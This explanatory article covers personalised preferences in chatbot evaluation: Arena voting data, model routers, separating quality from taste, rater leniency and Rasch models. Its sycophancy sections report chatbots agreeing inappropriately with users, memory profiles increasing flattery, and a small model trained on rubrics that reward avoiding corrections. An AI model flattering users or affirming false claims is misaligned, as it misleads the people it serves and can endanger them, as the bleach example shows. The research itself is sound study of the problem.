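If the answer without the link is better in other respects by one unit in the formula, and nobody cares about links, 73% of users will choose it. But if a link adds three units for half the users and subtracts three for the rest, only 55% will, because most people's choice depends on the link. Differences in taste therefore make votes less responsive to everything else, and researchers can detect this in pooled data.

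In the real votes, tastes varied most for links, followed by emoji and tables. A user with average tastes would choose an answer with a table over an otherwise identical one 54% of the time, but 42% of users would lean towards the one without. Similarly, 46% of users dislike emoji, whereas only 9% prefer shorter answers.

The average user would choose an answer scored 10 for accuracy over one scored 7 only 57% of the time, but would choose a 7 over a 3 73% of the time. A user at the 75th percentile cares 1.6 times as much about accuracy as the average user, and 16% of users don't care about it at all. The 16% figure depends heavily on the assumed distribution of preferences. When Fradkin and colleagues allowed negative weights, 10% of users mildly preferred less accurate answers. Sorting users into three types fitted the votes better, and 35% of users then gave accuracy almost no weight.

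A low accuracy weight can also come from errors by the model that scored the answers. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, put answers in the same low, middle or high band 81% of the time, but agreed with only 46% of the middle ratings. Some users may want accurate answers but fail to notice mistakes, as Farah does when she skims past the bleach.

### Would another model suit people better?

Fradkin and colleagues next simulated 1,000 users and collected answers from ten models to 4,916 questions. None of these models is current. Gemini 2.5 Pro suited the average user best, so they used it as the baseline, but another model was best for 53% of the simulated users.

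Switching helps less than that figure suggests. If each user always got their own best model, they would prefer its answers to Gemini's 55% of the time, counting users who stay with Gemini as ties. Among users who switch, the rate would be about 59%.

The 53% figure also relies on tastes for model attributes that voters couldn't see, such as the amount of text a model can take in. These attributes must reflect something about the answers that the 13 features miss. When users differed only in their tastes for style, 27% of them had a different best model from the average user.

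A service can gain more by using software called a router, which collects answers from several models and picks one. The table shows how often simulated users would prefer each method's answer to Gemini's ordinary answer. The last two rows use a subset of 100 questions.

| How the answer is chosen | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| Best of ten models for the average user | 54% |
| One fixed model for each user | 55% |
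| Best of ten Gemini answers for this user | 61% |
| Best of ten models for this user | 65% |
| Gemini with instructions about this user's tastes | 68% |
| Best of six models for this user, with and without such instructions | 77% |

The increase from 54% to 65% is the main evidence that it helps to know the user as well as the question. But a large part of the 65% comes from having ten answers to choose from, since choosing from ten Gemini answers gives 61%. In a direct comparison, the personal router's pick from ten models beats its pick from ten Gemini answers 55% of the time.

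The personal router often chooses models that do worse on benchmarks. Its choices average 63 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines seven tests, compared with 68 for the router that knows only the question and 70 for Gemini. This doesn't mean that users prefer worse answers, because differences between models explain only 9% of the variation in accuracy scores in the Arena data. A model with a lower benchmark score can easily give the more accurate answer to a particular question.

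### Learning tastes and acting on them

A real service wouldn't know its users' tastes in advance, so Fradkin and colleagues simulated a router that learns them from choices between pairs of answers. Ten choices closed 29% of the gap in value between the two routers, and forty closed 58%. After forty choices, the learning router beat Gemini 60% of the time.

These results are optimistic, because the simulated users followed the formula exactly and had fixed tastes drawn from a distribution already given to the router. The router also had access to all ten answers before choosing. When it had to choose a model without seeing the answers, its win rate with 40 past choices was only 53%, or 54% if it also used the question.

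Steering, which means telling one model what the user likes, takes less computation because the model generates only one answer. The researchers turned each of 100 simulated users' strongest tastes into up to four instructions, such as "Do not use any emojis". Gemini's steered answers beat its unsteered ones 68% of the time when judged by the intended user's tastes, but had no advantage on average when judged by another user's. Instructions based on 40 choices achieved 63% of the gain in value that instructions based on the user's true tastes did.

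The test is partly circular, because the same tastes are used to write the instructions and to score the answers. It mainly shows that Gemini follows instructions about style without losing much accuracy. Links account for 42% of the gain, and the formula counts a link even if it doesn't work. If nobody valued links, the steered answers would beat the baseline 61% of the time instead of 68%.

### Why predicted wins don't prove lasting tastes

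Each win rate is an average of probabilities from the fitted formula, so any error in the formula affects them all. Nobody voted on the answers that the routers or the steered models would have served. Finding out whether people would choose the personal router's answers over Gemini's 65% of the time would require showing them both sets of answers.

Real votes give the formula some support. It predicted held-out Arena votes better than a simpler version that gives everyone the same tastes, typically assigning the recorded choice a probability about 1.6% higher in relative terms. Some of that improvement came from letting tastes depend on the question. The formula has no information about who is voting, so it can't use individual tastes to predict a particular vote.

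Fradkin and colleagues treat every vote as if it came from a different person, so they can't tell whether those tastes last. In the example with links, 55% of users chose the better answer because half of all users always loved links and the other half always hated them. The result would be the same if everybody loved links half the time, perhaps when they needed a source, and hated them the rest of the time.

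Separating lasting differences between people from temporary variation requires repeated choices by the same people, as does separating preference from error in a rating. Arena links only some votes to the same voter, mostly within one sitting, and the study doesn't use those links. If much of the variation is temporary, 40 past choices will be far less useful than the simulations suggest.

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in 1.8 million Arena votes. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the votes between them that produced a winner, but their results against other models implied only 60.3%. Voters may differ in how much they like features the two models share, which makes votes against other models more variable but cancels out when the two are compared with each other. Or each voter may find it easier to tell which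 of two similar answers is better. Arena's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Neither of the two studies of personal preferences shows that any particular person has their own lasting ranking of models. Gârbacea and colleagues know which votes belong to the same user, but they have too few votes from each. Fradkin and colleagues have many votes but no histories of individual voters, though their study does make it plausible that different models suit different people.

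Showing this for one person would take a lot of votes. If Ines preferred another model to Gemini 59% of the time, she would have to compare the two about 240 times for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The most active of the 115 users asked 380 questions, but 20 models make 190 possible pairs, so each pair would come up only about twice. It would be easier to test many users together. Researchers could fit a ranking to each person's early votes, shrunk towards the global order, and check whether it predicts that person's votes a few weeks later better than the global order does.

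## When does a stable preference fail to measure quality?

Suppose more votes did show that Farah prefers one model to another, month after month. A developer could then predict her choices but still wouldn't know whether the model she prefers gives better answers, because that depends on what the developer means by "better".

### What the score is supposed to measure

Test designers use the word "construct" for the property a score is supposed to measure. Say Farah likes answers with tables. Her preference is relevant if the construct is her satisfaction with a chatbot, and a judge that ignored it would measure her satisfaction badly. It is irrelevant to factual accuracy, because the wrong quantity of vinegar in a recipe is just as wrong in a table as in a paragraph. Some constructs fall in between, such as how quickly she can find the right quantity. A table might help her do that, and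 a developer could check by timing her.

The same disagreement between raters can be useful for one purpose and a nuisance for another. In labelling religious speech, for example, Kraus and Kroll expect people to agree that "Easter is a Christian holiday" states a fact, but to disagree about a sentence that pities some suffering men and ends with "Bless them!" A developer who wants to know how readers interpret the second sentence needs their disagreement, but one who only wants to know whether it names a religion doesn't, because it plainly names none.

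A single score for a chatbot's answer often mixes several constructs, as the kettle scores do, so a judge that predicts the score correctly doesn't measure any of them separately.

### Four kinds of stable disagreement

People can consistently disagree with the crowd for very different reasons. Ines scores short answers higher because she only wants the instructions, which is a relevant taste if the answers are for her. Priya, a chemist, has uncommon expertise, and she gives a very low score to the version of the detailed answer that recommends adding bleach, while most people give it an 8. Tom scores long answers higher because he takes length as a sign of care, a bias he would be embarrassed to discover and would disown. Marek has a prejudice he endorses. He marks down every answer from a company he dislikes, and when somebody points this out, he replies that he means to.

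Each of the four raters would repeat their scores next month. Their ratings look alike in that each shows a lasting gap between one person and everyone else. To tell them apart, a developer has to change something about the answers or about what the raters know. The table shows the expected results.

| Test | Ines | Priya | Tom | Marek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the company names | No change | No change | No change | Score changes |
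| Lengthen the answer with repetition | Score falls | Little change | Score rises | Little change |
| Check the facts | No error behind her choice | Confirms her objection | Longer answer is no more accurate | Disliked company's answer is no less accurate |
| Show the rater the result and ask again | Keeps her choice | Keeps her choice | Changes his mind | Keeps his choice |

Asking the raters again isn't enough by itself, since three of the four keep their choices. The fact check supports Priya's choice, and swapping the company names shows that Marek's depends on the name. His endorsement shows that the preference is his own, but a company's name has no bearing on whether vinegar dissolves limescale. If he were deciding which company to pay, his dislike of one could be a good reason to choose another.

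Swapping names, or the order of two answers, is the cleanest of these tests. The text stays the same, so any change in the verdict must come from something else, as with the Arena voters who favoured the answer on the left. Changing length alone is harder, because a shorter answer usually leaves something out. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested automated evaluators on pairs of answers to Chatbot Arena questions. The answers in each pair differed in one feature, such as length or jargon, and the paper compared how often people and models preferred the altered version. For reward models, the mismatch with people was above 50% for vagueness and jargon but about 15% for structure. Language-model judges differed from people most on length and vagueness.

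Such a comparison can't detect a bias that people and models share. It also averages over people, so opposite tastes can cancel out, as in the earlier example of links. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 66,540 choices from word count alone and were right 50.8% of the time, but individual users may still care about length.

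A pattern can also be stable because of a fault in the data. Eldagla and colleagues found that the released code for LoRe, one of the reward-factorisation methods described earlier, stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list with brackets and quotation marks. A model could tell the two apart by their punctuation. After the researchers corrected the formatting, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%.

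### Splitting a score into quality and taste

It would be convenient if software could separate quality from taste using the ratings alone. Leaving out leniency and random error, write the score that user u gives to answer x as

s_u(x) = q(x) + t_u(x)

where q is the quality that everyone shares and t_u is the user's personal taste. Now pick any function g of the answer, such as one point for containing a table, and move it from one term to the other:

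q′(x) = q(x) + g(x)
t′_u(x) = t_u(x) − g(x)

The two changes cancel, so every predicted score stays the same, and no number of ratings can show which version is correct. In the first version, liking tables is a taste many people happen to share. In the second, tables make an answer better, and some people fail to appreciate them.

The usual solution is to require that tastes average zero across the raters. Averaging both sides of the first equation then gives q(x) as the raters' mean score. This fixes the split between quality and taste, but it makes "quality" depend on who took part. Ines, Tom and Farah gave the brief kettle answer 8, 5 and 6, and the detailed one 6, 7 and 9. Suppose two more people join who score exactly as Ines does.

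| Raters | Quality of brief | Quality of detailed | Ines's taste for brief | Ines's taste for detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, Tom and Farah | 6.3 | 7.3 | +1.7 | −1.3 |
| The same three and two more like Ines | 7.0 | 6.8 | +1.0 | −0.8 |

Both rows predict 8 and 6 for Ines. The brief answer is now the better one, although neither the answers nor anyone's opinion of them has changed. An ordinary reward model, which has no taste term, makes the same choice implicitly. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) likens fitting one reward function to "postulating a single user" who has the population's average preference.

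More elaborate methods usually have a similar rule built in. Eldagla and colleagues represent a user's preferences as a shared set of weights on an answer's features plus a personal deviation, and penalise both for being large. If λ_s is the strength of the penalty on the shared weights and λ_p the strength of the penalty on the deviations, then for any given set of users' total weights, the penalties are smallest when

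shared weights = λ_p / (λ_p + λ_s) × the average user's weights

In one of the researchers' settings, λ_p = 10 and λ_s = 0.01, the shared part is 99.9% of the average user, so it includes whatever the average user likes, for good reasons or bad. On Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices from five countries, the shared part leaned slightly towards confidence and formatting, even after the researchers removed what it had in common with the reward model they started from. The size of this lean depended partly on which language model had written the examples that defined each concept.

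Setting all the personal deviations to zero changed accuracy on Community Alignment by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The method did find personal tastes that Eldagla and colleagues had planted in artificial data, where a user's own weights were 40 points more accurate than another user's. But they caution that real tastes may be weaker or take another form. Even if personal terms don't help, the shared term may not measure quality, since everyone can share a bias.

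### A split in public use

A large social network already publishes decisions based on a split of this kind. On Community Notes, the fact-checking programme of X (formerly Twitter), volunteers write notes about misleading posts and rate each other's notes as helpful or unhelpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the method under the programme's original name:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint

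The software estimates all of these terms from the ratings. If a note appeals to only one camp, the last term explains most of its support. If it appeals to people across the range of viewpoints, the third term, which is the note's public score, has to be high.

But here too, part of a prediction can move from one term to another. If two camps of raters have viewpoints of −1 and +1, and a note has a viewpoint of 0.3 and a helpfulness of 0.2, then helpfulness plus the product of the two viewpoints contributes −0.1 for the first camp and 0.5 for the second. If the camps are instead at 0 and 2 and the note's helpfulness is −0.1, the contributions are the same. The note's helpfulness score has changed from positive to negative, although every prediction is unchanged. Penalties on large values determine where zero lies on the viewpoint scale, and they tend to place it near the middle of the current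 raters.

Wojcik and colleagues used survey experiments as well as ratings to show that the scores were useful. They randomly assigned people to see notes and measured whether the notes changed their agreement with the claims in a potentially misleading post. The notes had effects comparable to those of professional fact-checks. When Twitter showed the selected notes on the site, people who saw them were also less likely to reshare the posts.

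### Fixing part of quality from outside

Evidence from outside the ratings can limit how much taste is counted as quality, or quality as taste. Mixing bleach and vinegar produces poisonous gas whether the raters are three people like Ines or three like Farah. If a developer requires the quality score to fall when an answer recommends the mixture, the penalty stands even if most raters like the answer. Facts can provide similar limits for quantities, sources and whether code works, but hardly for whether tables are nice to read.

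Choosing which facts matter is still a value judgment. A chemist can establish that the gas is harmful, but not that a hazard should count for more than dull writing. A developer who checks for safety but not for cost has also made a value judgment. The survey experiments on Twitter have a similar limit, because a persuasive but false note could make people stop believing a true claim. A fall in belief is therefore a success only if somebody has correctly judged the claim to be misleading.

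The objection is right, but it applies just as much to averaging, which gives every recruited rater an equal say about everything, including chemistry. Giving raters an equal say is also a value judgment, and it's harder to notice because it takes effect through recruitment. A developer can at least publish a rule about dangerous advice for users to dispute.

The rule needn't treat every claim as true or false. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) built a grader that first labels the user's claim. The labels include "valid", "invalid" and "contested" (experts or evidence disagree), with separate labels for religious or value-based claims and for personal experiences that nobody else can verify. The grader then checks whether a chatbot agreed with a claim when it should have objected. On 299 examples, it matched the majority of three of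 the paper's own authors 92% of the time, after the three had discussed their disagreements. An outside group might judge the examples differently.

### Are some judges better placed than others?

An average counts the ratings of Priya the chemist and Tom, who is impressed by length, equally. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that people's judgments don't deserve equal weight, even about beauty. He accepted that beauty exists in the mind and not in objects, but he thought it absurd to rank John Ogilby, a minor poet, with Milton. In his view, certain qualities naturally please people, but many people are poorly placed to notice them.

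He illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a barrel of wine. Both say it's good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everybody laughs at them. When the barrel is empty, there is an old key on a leather strap at the bottom. Priya's low score for the bleach answer is a disagreement of this kind, and a judge that learned from the average would treat her score as an oddity.

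Hume lists five things that make a good judge: good sense, practice, experience of comparing works, freedom from prejudice, and delicacy, the ability to notice small ingredients. He defines the standard of taste as "the joint verdict" of such judges. Marek would not qualify, since Hume asks critics to set aside friendship or enmity with an author. Hume still allows for differences in taste. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty, and one person may enjoy concise writing while another enjoys a fuller style, which is almost exactly how Ines and Farah differ. He calls such preferences "innocent and unavoidable" and says that no standard can decide between them.

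He also asks critics to judge a work by its purpose and from the position of its intended audience, so someone grading a summary written for Ines should consider what Ines needs. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume’s Standard of Taste* (2024) goes further, arguing that the joint verdict includes blameless differences, so good judges don't have to converge. On that reading, a panel of experts could approve both kettle answers without choosing one as better.

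A standard objection to Hume's argument is that it is circular. If good works are the ones that good judges approve, and good judges are the people who approve good works, we can't identify either without already knowing the other. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, replies that Hume can identify some good works without relying on good judges, because those works have pleased people for centuries and in many countries. Critics can draw rules from those works, and a person who notices a breach that others missed has shown delicacy. Windsor admits that this test of time is not fully reliable. Caravaggio, for example, fell out of favour in the seventeenth century and regained it only in the twentieth.

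A developer can't wait centuries to find out whether an answer about kettles was good, but can imitate the key in the barrel by planting errors in some answers and recording which raters notice them. This avoids the circle because the developer already knows about the errors. It only identifies people who are good at finding errors of that type, so Priya's success with the bleach doesn't make her an authority on whether six paragraphs are too many.

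Windsor discusses a second objection, from the philosopher Peter Kivy. Kivy argues that calling a judge sensible already expresses approval, so Hume has only moved the value judgment from the work to the judge. Hume's answer is that everyone agrees on what makes a good critic. Windsor doubts this, and suggests that people may best appreciate some dance music while intoxicated. The objection has less force when the construct is narrow. For example, few people would deny that a chemist is better placed than a layperson to judge whether a mixture is poisonous.

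The same question arises for Community Notes. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out that its formula gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology, and they propose a version that takes rater quality into account. Any such system needs a good measure of that quality, since scoring raters by agreement with the majority would penalise Priya and scoring them by consistency would reward Marek.

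### Shared requirements first, taste second

Suppose Farah asks a chatbot whether she can add bleach to the vinegar, and it drafts three answers. Her personalised judge has learned that her scores depend 50% on explanation, 30% on a confident tone and only 20% on accuracy, because she skims. Each draft has a mark out of 10 for each quality.

| Draft | Explanation | Confidence | Accuracy | Farah's score | Passes a safety check |
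|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Yes", with six fluent paragraphs | 9 | 10 | 0 | 7.5 | No |
| B: "No", with a hesitant explanation of the gas | 7 | 6 | 10 | 7.3 | Yes |
| C: "No", in one sentence | 2 | 8 | 10 | 5.4 | Yes |

If the judge's single score decides, Farah gets draft A, which is confident, false and dangerous, even though the judge is right about her taste. A two-stage design first removes A with a check that is the same for everybody, then uses each person's judge to choose between B and C. Farah gets B, and Ines, whose judge favours short answers, gets C.

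If the developer instead increases the weight on accuracy but keeps it below 50%, a completely false answer with full marks for everything else still beats a completely accurate one with no other marks. Above 50%, losing one point of accuracy outweighs gaining one point on each of Farah's other wishes, even if the error is a slightly wrong soaking time. A separate check can reject the dangerous error and leave the trivial one to the score.

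Deciding what belongs in the first stage is difficult. A minimum length would impose Farah's taste on Ines. Nor should an answer fail for including contested claims, unless it presents them as settled. Some requirements apply to everyone but depend on personal facts. For example, every answer must respect known allergies, which rules out peanuts for one family and nothing for another.

### What happens when chatbots know their users

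Much of the worry about personalisation concerns sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots with memory, defines it as prioritising alignment with the user over objectivity or accuracy. It counts a chatbot as sycophantic if it agrees with false claims or confirms a made-up memory that isn't in its records.

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tried to separate tone from substance. Affective alignment means matching the user emotionally, for example through warmth and reassurance. Epistemic independence means keeping to one's own view of what is true when the user disagrees. They gave nine models the same questions with and without a persona, which was drawn at random from 500 written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini then compared the two answers. A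 result of 50% means the persona made no difference.

| The personalised answer was ... | Personal advice | Moral disputes in which the user was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| more emotionally validating | 66% | 64% |
| more hedged | 70% | 68% |
| more accepting of the user's view of the problem | 27% | 51% |

So the answers became warmer and more tentative, but not more willing to accept the user's view of the problem. In the moral disputes, personalisation also did not change how much blame the models assigned to the user. For personal advice, the models questioned the user's framing more often. Kelley and Riedl interpret this as greater independence. A simpler possible explanation is that the judge counted changes of subject as challenges to the framing, since the personas had nothing to do with the questions and a model that brought up the user's anxious personality would be changing the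 subject.

The study reports the opposite effect in debates, where the personalised answer was more "open" to the user's position 70% of the time. But the judge's instructions defined openness partly by words such as "might" and "perhaps", which the study elsewhere counts as tone. Some of this result may therefore reflect hedging already counted as tone.

A longer test gives better evidence about changes of position. One copy of Qwen3 235B defended a view for ten rounds while another copy attacked it. Telling the defender about the attacker's persona did not significantly change how often it gave in. When the attacker also argued from invented personal experience, the odds that the defender had switched sides were about 2.4 times as high as with ordinary arguments. This shows that personal stories persuade the model, but it doesn't quite show that information about a user makes the model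 compliant.

On exam questions with known answers, personas hardly mattered. When a user insisted on a wrong answer, accuracy in philosophy fell by an average of 14 percentage points without a persona and 15 with one. The results in law were similar.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta found a clearer effect with profiles that fitted the question. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a chatbot to agree inappropriately with a particular invented person. Across 14 models, placing that person's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, which may explain why random personas didn't affect results on the exam questions. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

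Both studies used invented people. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied 38 students who used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice with and without this history. A memory profile summarising the user increased overly agreeable answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 mini, but had no significant effect on Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1. Unrelated synthetic conversations also made Llama 4 Scout more agreeable, so not all of the effect of added context is personal. The students also judged whether explanations of political topics reflected their views. Adding the history made the explanations reflect those views more only when the model had guessed them correctly.

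### What happens when approval is the target

These experiments measure how a model uses information about a user. Training a model to win someone's approval is a different intervention, and the evidence about it is less direct.

Optimising for approval would be clearly dangerous if people reliably preferred answers that agreed with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for this preference in existing human choices. In Chatbot Arena, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 28% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 20%, and the rest were ties. On Community Alignment, the figures were 16% and 14%. Much of this preference was harmless, because the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap in favour of agreement widened to 23 points in Arena, while on Community Alignment the less agreeable answer was preferred slightly more often. The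 effect of optimising for approval would therefore depend on who was approving and what they were asking about.

The researchers also trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to score well with automated judges. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to reward agreement, and a language model wrote the rubrics. One rubric told the judge to reward answers that avoid corrections even when the user is wrong about the facts. After 1,000 training steps, models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained to do the opposite. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew during training. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. The study shows that a rubric can teach sycophancy, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary rubrics do so.

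None of these studies trained a chatbot using a judge personalised to one person and then checked the chatbot's facts, so we can only predict what would happen, but simple arithmetic gives reason for concern. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's drafts contain a serious error that Farah would miss, and these drafts appeal to her half a standard deviation more than the others because they sound confident. If her judge picks the most appealing of 16 drafts, and appeal follows a bell curve, about 20% of the answers she receives will contain such an error, double the rate in the original drafts.

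Suppose we add a shared check that catches 90% of the faulty drafts and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. Of every 1,000 drafts, it removes 90 faulty and 45 good ones, and 1.2% of the rest are faulty. If Farah's judge then picks from 16 drafts that passed, about 2.5% of her answers will contain an error. That is far lower than 20%, but still about twice the rate among the drafts that passed, because the errors the check misses are also the ones that appeal to her.

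## Can scores from personalised judges be compared?

Suppose a judge that imitates Tom gives model X's answers an average of 3.2 out of 5, and a judge that imitates Farah gives model Y's answers an average of 3.6. Y may have scored higher only because Farah is a more generous marker than Tom. Each average depends on both the model's merits and the judge's leniency, and nobody can separate the two from these numbers alone because each judge has scored a different model.

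### Correcting for leniency

To separate differences between judges from differences between models, a developer can have both judges score the same set of answers, known as anchor items. Say judge A averages 2.8 on the anchors and judge B averages 3.5. Both scored identical answers, so the 0.7 gap comes from the judges and not from the models.

| | Judge A on model X | Judge B on model Y |
|---|---|---|
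| Average score | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Same judge's average on the anchors | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Difference | +0.4 | +0.1 |

X now leads by 0.3, which reverses the apparent order, but the correction is also uncertain. If the gap between the two judges has a standard deviation of 0.8 across anchors, the average gap over 25 anchors has a standard error of 0.16, and X's lead is less than twice that. Using 100 anchors would halve the standard error.

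*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) found a reversal of this kind at the top of a real leaderboard. It tested 28 chatbots as emotional companions, with three language models as judges. Models tend to favour products from their own maker, so a common precaution is to leave out the judge from the same company. With that precaution, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 8.43 and GPT-5.5 averaged 8.30. But Claude was also the strictest judge, so Claude's average left out the strictest scores while GPT-5.5's included them. Subtracting each judge's leniency put GPT-5.5 ahead, with 8.29 to Claude's 8.20.

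This shows that Claude's lead came from the choice of judges, but not that GPT-5.5 is the better companion. When Liu and colleagues fitted the scores from all three judges together, Claude and GPT-5.5 were only 0.03 points apart, which the researchers treat as a tie.

Anchors can remove an average difference between judges but not their disagreements about particular items. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks and the strictest 189 below. Their correlations with the human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56, because leniency doesn't affect correlation. Correcting each model with ten human-marked essays reduced its typical error from 191 points to 167, and using 100 essays reduced it to 160. The remaining error comes from disagreement about individual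 essays, including errors in the human marks.

Amazon's Nova Lite, a strict model, wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, giving them fails when their human marks were above a pass mark of 600. After the correction, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, up from 1%. A developer who needs pass-or-fail decisions would still get about a quarter of them wrong.

The judges must also score the anchors under the same instructions as everything else. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), changing the scoring protocol moved four AI raters' average scores by 22 to 46 points out of 100. The shift differed so much between raters that their rankings under the two protocols weren't comparable.

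### Rasch models

Subtracting an anchor average treats every step on the scale as equally large. A judge may find it easy to raise a 3 to a 4 but almost never give a 5. Many-facet Rasch models, which exam boards have long used to compare examiners, allow for this. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied one to language models. Adapted to chatbots, their formula is

log(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = model quality − item difficulty − judge severity − threshold k

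The left side is the log-odds that a judge gives a score of k rather than k − 1. Severity is how harshly the judge scores, and the threshold for k is how hard that score is to reach. Suppose quality minus difficulty minus threshold is 0.5. Between k and k − 1, a judge with a severity of 0 chooses k 62% of the time, and a judge with a severity of 1 chooses it 38% of the time.

The software estimates all the terms together. Judges don't all have to score the same items, as long as their sets of items overlap enough to link all the judges, directly or through other judges. If judges A and B both score some items, and B and C both score others, the model can place A and C on one scale.

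Sachdeva and Boudol tested nine language models on social media comments that people had already rated by answering ten questions about hatefulness. They fixed the scores of the comments and the difficulty of the questions at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated how severe each model was. All nine were more likely than the median person to rate a given comment as hateful.

They then checked whether one severity number per model was enough, by letting severity vary from question to question. Of the 90 combinations of model and question, 30 differed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. Relative to that prediction, the models were especially likely to label a comment hate speech, but generally less likely to label it dehumanising or a call for violence. Severity also depended on the target, so a single correction per model would miss both kinds of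 variation. All nine models, for instance, were more likely to rate comments about Muslims as hateful than their overall severity predicted.

Researchers in the Rasch tradition insist on invariance, meaning that the test must work the same way whoever does the rating. If their formula fits the ratings badly, they treat this as a warning about the test or the raters, rather than adding terms to the formula until it fits. This is a serious obstacle for personalised judges, because they are built to capture the unusual reactions that make the formula fit badly.

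### When judges apply different criteria

The kettle scores show the problem. Ines gave the brief answer 8 and the detailed one 6, while Farah gave them 6 and 9. Suppose their judges score all brief and detailed answers this way, and a developer uses anchors to find which judge is more lenient.

| Anchor items | Ines's judge | Farah's judge | Ines's judge appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| All brief | 8 | 6 | 2 points more lenient |
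| Half brief, half detailed | 7 | 7.5 | 0.5 points stricter |
| All detailed | 6 | 9 | 3 points stricter |

The correction depends entirely on the developer's choice of anchors, and none of the three rows is the right one. A Rasch model fitted to the same scores would have the same problem, because it estimates one severity for each judge, and that estimate would depend on the mix of answers.

Even if everyone accepted one set of anchors, the adjusted scores would compare how well different models suit different people. In the first example, +0.4 describes how well X suits Tom and +0.1 describes how well Y suits Farah, so Farah can't use these scores to choose between the models. The developer can help her choose by having her judge score both models, which takes little work once the judge exists. Her leniency then affects both scores equally and cancels out. The developer can do the same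 with Tom's judge, but the two judges may rank the models in opposite orders.

### A majority ranking may not exist

Voting seems a natural way to combine such rankings, because it uses only the order in which each judge puts the models. But the votes may not produce an order. Suppose three judges rank three models like this:

| Judge | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines's | X | Y | Z |
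| Tom's | Y | Z | X |
| Farah's | Z | X | Y |

Model X beats model Y by two votes to one, since Ines's and Farah's judges prefer it. Y beats Z and Z beats X by the same margin. Whichever model the developer puts first, a majority would prefer a different one. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. It can arise even when each judge is consistent, and asking the same judges about more answers won't resolve it.

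Each of the three people has a clear favourite, but a Bradley-Terry fit would give all three models the same score, because each model wins three of its six comparisons. A reader might take the equal scores to mean that the models are interchangeable.

Averaging scores usually produces an order, but that order may depend on how people use the scale. Suppose Ines's judge gives X, Y and Z scores of 9, 6 and 5, Tom's gives them 5, 7 and 6, and Farah's gives them 7, 6 and 8. X wins with an average of 7.0, against 6.3 for each of the others. If Tom's judge gave Y a 10 instead of a 7, Y would win with 7.3, even though no judge had changed its ranking. Tom might like Y that much, or he might just give high scores more readily. Rescaling every judge's scores to the same spread would stop him from having more influence, but it assumes that everyone cares equally about the choice.

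Cycles may be uncommon. If three judges ranked three models at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6%, would produce a cycle. People's tastes usually overlap, which makes cycles rarer, while a longer list of models makes them more likely. Since cycles can still occur, a developer should publish the rule for combining rankings before seeing the results.

### More verdicts don't replace more people

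A personalised judge can produce a hundred thousand verdicts overnight, but they all represent the same person. Let the rater variance be how much people differ in the average score they would give a model, and the item variance be how much one person's scores vary from answer to answer. If R raters each judge n different items, the standard error of the overall average is

standard error = √(rater variance / R + item variance / (R × n))

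With a rater variance of 0.25 and an item variance of 1, the results are:

| Design | Total verdicts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 raters, 200 items each | 1,000 | 0.23 |
| 5 raters, 20,000 items each | 100,000 | 0.22 |
| 50 raters, 20 items each | 1,000 | 0.08 |

Collecting a hundred times as many verdicts from the same five people barely reduces the standard error, because the first term under the root depends only on R. If the developer treated the thousand verdicts in the top row as independent opinions, they would calculate a standard error of 0.035, less than a sixth of the real one.

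The formula assumes that the raters judge different items. If all 50 raters judged the same 20 items, and half of the item variance came from some questions being harder for the model, the standard error would be about 0.17. The formula also assumes that the judges imitate their raters perfectly. Twenty verdicts are far too few to build and test a judge for one person, so each additional rater takes hours of human work, while adding items takes little.

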